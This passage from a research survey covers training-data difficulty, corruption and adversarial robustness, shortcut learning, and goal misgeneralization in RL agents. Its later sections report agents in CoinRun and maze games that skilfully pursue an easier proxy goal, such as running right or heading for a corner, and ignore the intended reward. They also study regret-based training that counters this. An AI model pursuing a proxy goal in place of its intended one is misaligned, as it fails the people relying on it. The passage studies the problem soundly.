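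The last row measures robustness to a specific change, from shorter problems to longer ones. The first row shows a failure to learn the training task at all. Models trained only on very simple problems also failed on the hardest ones.

### Gains from adding hard problems

Hard problems can still help a model that has first trained on a broad mix of problems. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming in two stages. The first used about 9,000 problems of varied difficulty, with eight attempts at each. The second used the hardest problems from a set of 175, starting with 72 and narrowing to 25, with at least 64 attempts at each. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, increasing the attempts from 8 to 64 raises the chance of a useful mix of correct and incorrect answers from about 8% to about 47%.

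They tested the model on an older set of 166 problems and on recent contests from two programming websites, LeetCode and Codeforces:

| Reinforcement learning | Older problems | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| Broad set only | 67.6% | 59.2% | 10.2% |
| Hard problems only | 63.6% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Broad set, then hard problems | 69.9% | 65.3% | 18.2% |
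| Same, with 109 more hard problems | 71.2% | 67.8% | 18.8% |

Training on hard problems lowered accuracy on LeetCode when the broad stage was skipped, but raised accuracy on every test when it followed that stage. This fits the theory that a model needs easier problems first. Difficulty may not explain all of the small gain in the last row, however, because that run also added data. The two contest sets contain only 32 and 33 problems, so differences of a few points on them are uncertain.

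Zhu and colleagues also trained on four problems at once, with eight attempts at each. Three of the problems started at success rates between 12% and 16%. After 60 steps, one had reached about 80%, another 36.7%, and the third was still at 12.5%. The starting success rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model can learn a problem.

An alternative to choosing problems by hand is to adjust their weights as the model learns. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted Group DRO to do this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, groups mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, and regroups them as the model improves. It gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. Using the average prevents a large group of easy problems from dominating because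 of its size.

Across three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Prompt-GDRO raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 10.6% relative to ordinary GRPO. Panaganti and colleagues present the method as a way to improve robustness on the hardest groups, but this figure measures accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The DRIVE results also measure accuracy. New contests make it less likely that a model has seen the answers, but they don't test a specific change in the inputs, as ImageNet-R does. So neither set of results shows that training on hard problems avoids the kind of loss that Lu's group found.

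Giving a problem more weight also does not help if the model never solves it. Prompt-GDRO multiplies the advantages by the weight, and when every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero. Panaganti's group tested a second method, Rollout-GDRO, that instead changes the number of attempts, giving more to uncertain problems and fewer to solved ones while keeping the average fixed. Its gain of 10.1% was almost the same as Prompt-GDRO's. Extra attempts can produce a rare first success, but if the true success rate is zero, they will not help until the model has learned something from easier problems.

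## Does robustness to one kind of difficulty carry over to others?

Robustness carries over mainly to changes that resemble those in the training data. Image classifiers trained on fine-grained noise handle other kinds of noise better but fog worse. Adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on backgrounds, and suppressing one shortcut can make another more harmful. These losses may not show in a single robustness score.

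### Noise and fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) traces the conflict between noise and fog to frequency. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more fine detail than a photograph. Fog and changes in contrast act mostly on low frequencies. A network trained on noise should therefore learn to ignore fine detail and depend more on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

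Yin's group trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured its accuracy on 15 corruptions. One of the training methods used AutoAugment, which was tuned only for clean accuracy. The group removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
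| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average, 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE (ordinary = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

In the last two rows, adversarial training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened the mean corruption error (mCE), because mCE compares errors as ratios. The rise in error from 5.1% to 13.0% on brightness therefore counts for more than the fall from 43.2% to 19.8% on glass blur.

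A separate experiment supports the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network and trained the network without noise. Accuracy rose to 87.7% on glass blur and fell to 81.9% on fog, the same pattern noise training produced.

This explanation does not account for the results on fog, however. The researchers also trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This should have helped on fog, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the densest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as less straightforward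 to achieve.

Training on many corruptions at once works better, but the benefit is uneven. Yin's group trained on every available corruption except the one they tested on. Accuracy on shot noise reached 93.4%, with the closely related speckle noise still in the training data. Accuracy on fog reached only 90.6%, barely above ordinary training, although AutoAugment's results show that higher accuracy was possible.

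### Measuring resemblance

If resemblance explains these results, a measure of it should predict which augmentations help. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built such a measure from the internal features of a trained network. They describe any alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it makes to those features. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

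$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $a$ ranges over 100,000 random alterations that the method produces and $c$ over random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until hardly any training pictures contained it.

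They then took nine basic operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its colours, and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Some resemblances are easy to miss, such as the one between motion blur and overlaid, shifted copies of a picture. Augmentations that move the picture therefore reduced errors on motion blur even though none of them contained blur. Removing the exact test corruptions from training, as AugMix's designers did, doesn't remove everything that resembles them.

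To test for this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that were least like those in ImageNet-C, matching the average difficulty for an ordinary network. The table gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points:

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
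| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its gain on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Several robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions were probably not just harder in general. Resemblance between the training images and the test corruptions doesn't explain everything, since repainted pictures look unlike any corruption in either set. The methods that kept most of their gains tended to produce a wider range of alterations, which makes them more likely to include something close to a new corruption.

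### From one attack to another

Training against an attack gives no guarantee against attacks outside that attack's budget, and two budgets can overlap without either containing the other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget that lets each number move by up to 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A budget that limits the length to 0.5 excludes any of those changes longer than 0.5, but it lets an attacker move a single number by 0.5, about 16 times the per-number limit.

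Robustness to one attack can fail to transfer to another, even when both have the same perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large single-step attacks had no robustness to multi-step attacks. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) also list reduced robustness to simple attacks among the drawbacks of adversarial training that earlier work found.

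The shape of the budget also affects which features a model learns, and so how it performs on inputs that nobody has attacked.

### Why adversarial training can strengthen a shortcut

An attacker who can move each feature of the toy data set by 0.5 can erase the core feature completely, since its size is 0.5. The spurious feature only shrinks from 2 to 1.5 in the majority examples. With non-negative weights $a$ and $b$, the worst-case margins are

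$$\text{majority: } 0.5a + 2b - 0.5(a+b) = 1.5b, \qquad \text{minority: } 0.5a - 2b - 0.5(a+b) = -2.5b$$

The core weight cancels out, so increasing it does not lower the loss under attack. A model that uses only the core feature has a loss of 0.69 on every attacked example, the same as guessing. A model that uses only the spurious feature, with a weight of about 1.6, has an average loss of 0.28. Adversarial training therefore favors the spurious-feature model, which misclassifies every cow on sand.

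Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect in linear regression, where the model predicts a number. In their set-up, the best model without attacks uses only core features, and the spurious features are merely correlated with them. The expected loss under attack is

$$L(\theta) = \left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

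Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the size of the weights, measured in a way that depends on the budget. If the budget limits the length of the change, the size is the length of the weight vector. If the budget limits the change to each feature separately, the size is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a model moves half of a weight of 1 from a core feature to a spurious feature of the same size. The length of the weight vector falls from 1 to 0.71, so an attack with a limit on its overall length does less damage. The sum of the weights stays at 1, so an attack with a separate limit on each feature does as much damage as before. But if the spurious feature is four times as large, it needs a weight of only 0.125 to contribute as much to the output, and the sum falls to 0.625. This is why Moayeri and colleagues found that training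 against per-feature attacks increased reliance on spurious features only when those features were larger than the core ones.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained networks, with 18 or 50 layers, on photographs. Ten had trained against attacks that limit the overall length of the change to an image, and ten against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. One test measured how much accuracy dropped when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from their own class. Nine of the ten length-limited networks had a larger drop than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten per-pixel ones did. In the most extreme case they report, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network. On Waterbirds, where they retrained only the last layer, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds grew in all ten length-limited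 networks and six of the ten per-pixel ones.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, which keeps the usual backgrounds, but it was lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual settings. ObjectNet also changes viewpoints and rotations, so backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

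In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected 15 classes, including snorkels and hockey pucks, for which the five most influential features in an adversarially trained network were all spurious. These classes are exceptions, since most of the influential features across ImageNet were core features. The researchers selected them without comparing the network with an ordinarily trained one.

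### When attacks weaken a shortcut

Wang, Pan and Wang reached a different result for some data sets in January 2026. They fitted a linear classifier to two noisy features, one of which was spuriously correlated with the label. They shifted every training example to make that classifier more likely to misclassify it, and fitted a second classifier to the shifted data. They tested both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label. The second classifier was more accurate than the first when the spurious correlation in the training data was moderate and the shift to each feature was small.

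The toy data set suggests a reason. The product of feature and label averages 0.5 for the core feature and 1.8 for the spurious one. An attack of 0.1 per feature lowers both averages by 0.1, so the core feature loses 20% of its signal and the spurious one loses 6%. If the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 60% of examples, its average would be 0.4, and the same attack would remove 25% of it, more than the core feature loses.

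The 2022 and 2026 findings come from settings that differ in the type of budget, the strength of the spurious correlation, and which feature is easier to use.

| Budget limits | Spurious correlation | Easier feature | Likely effect on shortcut reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole change | Any | Either | Increase, or no consistent benefit |
| Each feature separately | Moderate | Either | Decrease, for small attacks |
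| Each feature separately | Strong | Core | Decrease |
| Each feature separately | Strong | Spurious | Increase |

The original toy data set belongs in the last row. Standard adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, produced the same pattern as the two-stage procedure. But all of the 2026 experiments used linear models on artificial data, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to measure how easily a model can separate the features of real photographs. Moayeri and colleagues' results for deep networks are therefore the better guide to image classifiers, at least where backgrounds are strong cues.

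### Suppressing one shortcut among several

Some methods that reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut increase its reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) names this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another appear. Just Train Twice had this problem on the paper's UrbanCars dataset in the comparison with SPARE. In the UrbanCars training pictures, the background and the nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both mislead in only 0.25% of pictures, or 20 of 8,000.

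Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a simple theory of how this happens. In a linear model, each feature adds its log-odds to the score for the right label when it agrees with that label, and subtracts them when it conflicts. Take a core feature that is right 90% of the time, worth 2.20, and two shortcuts that are right 95% of the time, worth 2.94 each. The table gives the total score for pictures in which the core feature is right, before and after training on pictures with random nearby objects:

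| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.20 | -0.75 |
| Both conflict | -3.69 | -0.75 |

A negative score means a wrong answer. Before the change, a helpful object offset a misleading background. Once the model ignores objects, a misleading background outweighs the car itself, and the model gets pictures wrong that it used to get right. The lowest score has risen, but not enough to correct any answers, so the model gets fewer groups right than before. Randomizing the background as well would leave a score of 2.20 in every row.

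Alavi proves that adding another randomized shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. When only half the training examples had randomized shortcuts, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model still partly relied on those shortcuts.

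Worst-group accuracy can therefore miss the problem. Li and colleagues instead report the drop in accuracy separately for an unusual background, an unusual object, and both together.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li's group also found a shortcut that nobody had put there on purpose. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. The researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

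| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | -26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, Cutout | 77.0% | -18.0 | +32 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | -16.8 | +36 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 60.1% | -17.3 | +52 |
| CLIP, without fine-tuning | 76.5% | -4.4 | +12 |
| SWAG, pretrained on 3.6 billion pictures, fine-tuned | 88.5% | -3.1 | +18 |

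Training on repainted pictures removes texture as a cue, but the watermark then raised carton accuracy even more than it did in the ordinary network. It also lowered accuracy across all classes by less, so the evidence for a trade-off is mixed. Models pretrained on much larger data sets were less affected, but all were still affected, possibly because web pictures of cartons, like those in CLIP's training data, often have watermarks too.

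These measurements date from 2023. The 2025 and 2026 results on CLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o-mini also varied widely between tests, but none of those experiments suppressed a known shortcut and then measured reliance on a second one.

*MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers but leaves open what happens when those shortcuts interact. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), it is also unclear how to reduce shortcuts effectively in models that are pretrained on general data and then fine-tuned.

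### Choosing a method without knowing the test

A researcher who chooses a method using the groups or corruptions in a test will usually overestimate how well it handles other changes. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training, even for methods that train without those labels. Group labels in the validation set can greatly affect results. Without them, Just Train Twice did worse on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA than ordinary training with well-chosen settings.

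Small validation sets add random error. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 500 validation images for UrbanCars, or about 62 for each of its eight groups. If the true accuracy on a group is 85%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods or stopping times may be due to chance.

Corruption benchmarks have a similar problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied separate corruptions for choosing settings, but according to Mintun and colleagues these are too similar to the test corruptions to show how a method handles unfamiliar ones. AugMix and Patch Gaussian have nearly equal errors on ImageNet-C (49.2% and 49.3%), but on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C their errors are 52.4% and 56.6%. Mintun's group recommends choosing methods on one set of corruptions and testing them on another that looks quite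 different. AutoAugment's designers tuned it without any corruptions, and it still had the highest average accuracy in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

Without any information about the shift, the problem is impossible to solve in general. Suppose the animal and the background in the toy data set were the same size and each matched the label 95% of the time. Swapping them would leave the statistics unchanged, so no algorithm could tell from the data which one to rely on.

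Alavi's method, PEEL, gets the missing information from edits that should leave the label unchanged, such as replacing a background. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a version of PEEL with a library of exact edits for each benchmark beat methods that use group labels, but such a library contains much of the same information as group labels. With automatically generated edits, the method did worse than with exact ones, though it still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks. Generated edits can also damage the core feature. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data, one such error among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

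## Can harder training levels change the goal an agent pursues?

Harder training levels can change the goal an agent pursues if they include situations where the intended goal and an easier substitute require different behaviour. An agent that has learned the substitute may skilfully pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, whereas an image classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong answers when the shortcut fails. In small mazes, training on levels where the agent has high regret (the gap between the best achievable return and the return it gets) has greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. The method works less well when a program has to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts, and it cannot help if the two goals never conflict in any of the levels available for training.

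### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of how well agents handle new levels. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, which is always at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin (the core feature) and ran to the end of the level (the shortcut). During training, "move right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin" and was apparently easier to learn.

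Counting how often such an agent gets the coin can hide the failure, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that cycled randomly through rightward moves and jumps did only 3.63 percentage points worse, and the agent's advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

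An agent's "goal" is a description of its behaviour, and different parts of the same agent can fit different descriptions. Langosco's agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor moved the agent through it in all 114 cases, leaving the spot with the highest predicted reward.

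Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The random positions may not need to cover the whole level, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also handled coins placed elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. When they then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

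### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied which training objectives rule out this failure. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing moves. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be its expected return on level $\theta$ under the true goal, where return is total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. Let $\tilde V(\pi;\theta)$ be its expected return under a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. The policy's regret is

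$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi \tilde V(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V(\pi;\theta)$$

For example, training on a maze with the cheese in the corner cannot discourage an agent from heading for the corner, because that is the best way to reach the cheese.

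A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret above $C$ under the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing for some $C$. A maze where walls completely enclose the cheese is not, because no policy can get any reward there under the true goal.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always plays perfectly for the corner loses nothing on the other 99% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Ignoring the cheese therefore lowers its average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this agent. If an adversary, a program that picks levels to maximize regret, chooses only the distinguishing levels, the same agent's average regret can be as high as 1.

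### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this comparison in two theorems. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in the training mix $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$, and let $\beta$ be their larger share in the deployment mix $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Let $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ on a mix of levels $\Lambda$.

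The theorem about ordinary training says that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ and returns run from 0 to 1, there is a policy that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and has

$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{but}\qquad G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) > \beta C$$

A policy can be almost optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal in deployment. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.95$ and $C = 0.9$, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.855 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

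The other theorem concerns minimax regret, an objective that makes the largest regret an adversary can cause as small as possible. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of this objective, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment:

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \le \varepsilon$$

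A policy that sees the whole level can, in principle, play every level optimally, so the minimum on the left is zero. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so regret on that mix cannot exceed the largest regret the adversary can cause, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every possible mix of levels must satisfy the minimax condition. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and the bound weakens to $\varepsilon + \delta$ if the adversary's choice falls short of the maximum regret by up to $\delta$.

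Group DRO applies a similar worst-case rule to labelled data, but it requires a group label for each example. A regret-maximizing adversary needs only the agent's regret on each level, so it can work without identifying the proxy goal or the distinguishing levels. However, regret is hard to calculate in most games.

### Three ways to choose training levels

The experiments compared random sampling with two algorithms designed to maximize regret. All three trained the same kind of neural network with the same reinforcement learning method, but they chose training levels differently.

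Domain randomization trains the agent on new levels drawn from a fixed distribution. If 1% of the levels in that distribution are distinguishing, about 1% of the agent's training levels are too.

Robust prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of high-regret levels, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments. It repeats the following steps:

1. Choose at random whether to search for levels or to train.
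2. To search, generate new levels, let the agent play them without learning from the results, and estimate its regret on each. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
3. To train, draw levels from the buffer, let the agent play them, update the agent and revise the regret estimates.

In the training step, the program favours levels with high estimated regret and levels whose estimates are old. According to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), favouring old estimates keeps the estimates in line with the current agent's performance.

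Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, explain that learning from newly generated random levels pulls the agent towards doing well on average, even if its worst-case performance suffers. If only a share $p$ of training comes from the buffer and returns run from 0 to 1, they can prove only that the agent's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the best possible. At $p = 0.5$ this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on buffer levels makes the gap zero, but the result assumes that agent and adversary have reached an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing alone, and real training may never reach one.

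Another way to find levels is ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). After each training step, it makes small random edits to the levels the agent has just played, estimates the agent's regret on the edited versions and keeps those with high estimates. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, assuming that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so one high-regret level can lead to many others that random generation might rarely produce. Their agents solved nearly all of the unfamiliar test mazes, while agents trained with prioritized level replay solved under 80%. The test measured skill in new mazes and included no proxy goal that could mislead the agent.

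Both regret-based algorithms need an estimate of regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two. The max-latest estimator subtracts the current agent's average return on a level from the highest return any attempt has achieved there during training:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}} = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

The oracle-latest estimator replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates from the map of the maze:

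$$\hat G_{\text{oracle-latest}} = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the agent has never reached it. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999 per step, the best possible return is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. The oracle estimate is therefore 0.98, but the max-latest estimate is zero, because the agent has no success to compare with its failures.

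### Results in three mazes

The experiments used three small mazes on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, modelled on earlier tests by Langosco's group:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The cheese is usually in the top left corner, but in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The cheese and a dish usually share a square, but in distinguishing levels their positions are independent. The proxy goal is to reach the dish, which ends the episode.
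- **Keys and Chests.** The agent spends a key to open each chest, and only chests give reward. Levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal values keys for their own sake, so the agent makes long detours to collect more than it needs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels:

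| Maze | Share needed with domain randomization | Result with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | Succeeded at shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | Depended on the estimator; ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization |

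ACCEL with the oracle estimator was highly robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%. Agents trained by domain randomization on too few distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. This is good evidence that they had learned the wrong goal rather than simply failed to learn to move through mazes.

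The adversaries' behavior also fits the intended explanation. Except with the max-latest estimator in Keys and Chests, they chose distinguishing levels more often than these occur in the underlying distribution, which gave the agent more practice on the cases where the proxy failed.

Regret-based training took about twice as long per run, roughly 80 minutes against 40 in the two cheese mazes, because the agent also had to play levels just to provide estimates. Longer training with domain randomization did not make up the difference. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually learned the right goal, but those trained with smaller shares improved little. Most regret-based methods had done better after 200 million steps.

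The thresholds also depend on how easy the proxy is to learn. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the network received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it received each position once, every method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on regret-based training. The 2% that helped in CoinRun and the 10% in Cheese in the Corner are therefore not general rules.

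When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls fixed and tried every cheese position, some agents that did well overall still had "blind spots", positions where they failed to get the cheese.

### When regret estimates are wrong

In Keys and Chests, the highest return achieved so far was a poor estimate of the best possible return. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent that is still learning rarely scores well on them by chance. The max-latest estimator then underestimates regret on these levels, and the adversary is less likely to choose them. The problem affected ACCEL more than prioritized level replay, probably because ACCEL's edits produced more of whichever levels the inaccurate estimates ranked highly.

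*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a robot navigation game, where it tested two common regret estimates on 2,500 levels. One estimate compares the highest return so far with a network's prediction of the agent's return, and the other averages how much better the agent does than predicted. Neither reliably picked out levels that the agent could solve only some of the time, and many high scores went to levels it had already mastered. The fault lay in the estimates, because exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it.

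Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, which they call learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Training on levels with high learnability beat domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL in four environments. The tests included each agent's success rate on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 solvable ones.

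Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The formula suggests it would fail if an agent always runs to the corner and never touches the cheese, because $p$ is then zero and the level scores zero, although its true regret is close to 1. The max-latest estimator has the same weakness. Exact regret would select the level, but the agent would still need to reach the cheese occasionally to learn from it, as with problems too hard for a language model to solve.

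One possible remedy is to train a second agent on the same levels and use its return to estimate the best possible return. An older method called PAIRED does this, but Jiang and colleagues found that in a car-racing game it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. *PACE*, a paper from May 2026, criticizes the existing estimates for depending on errors in the agent's own predictions. It instead scores a level by how much training on that level changes the agent's parameters, which measures learning more directly but no longer estimates regret.

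### Levels the adversary cannot reach

Prioritized level replay can only replay levels that its generator has produced. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, there were none to replay, and the agents learned the proxy. The main version of ACCEL failed for the same reason. Its edits changed walls and starting positions but never moved the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could place the cheese anywhere. It found levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy goal, and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the generator produced no such levels. The designer did not have to name the proxy goal but did have to allow the cheese to move. The adversary cannot vary the property that separates two goals if the designer never thinks to make it variable.

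The reward must also be correct in the levels the adversary finds. If the reward program mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, going there would be the best policy, and regret-based training would reinforce the mistake. This is a serious assumption because the adversary looks for rare cases, which designers are more likely to have overlooked when they wrote the reward.

### Why not choose the levels with the lowest return?

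An adversary could avoid estimating the best possible return by simply choosing levels where the agent scores worst. This fails if some levels are impossible. Consider an agent that always goes to the corner, and three mazes with a best return of either 0.98 or zero:

| Maze | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
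| Cheese enclosed by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's return is zero in both of the last two mazes, so an adversary that minimizes return does not favor the solvable one. Once the agent learns to reach the cheese, only the impossible maze still has a return of zero, so the adversary will choose it. Regret avoids this problem because it is the best possible return minus the agent's return. Reducible loss is similar, since it is the model's loss minus the loss that no training could remove.

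Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the low-return rule by changing only the score their algorithms used. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable levels filled about 80% of the buffer for most training mixes, although only about 18% of ordinary generated levels were unsolvable. The agents failed on distinguishing levels and did badly on ordinary ones because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

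### When learning stagnates

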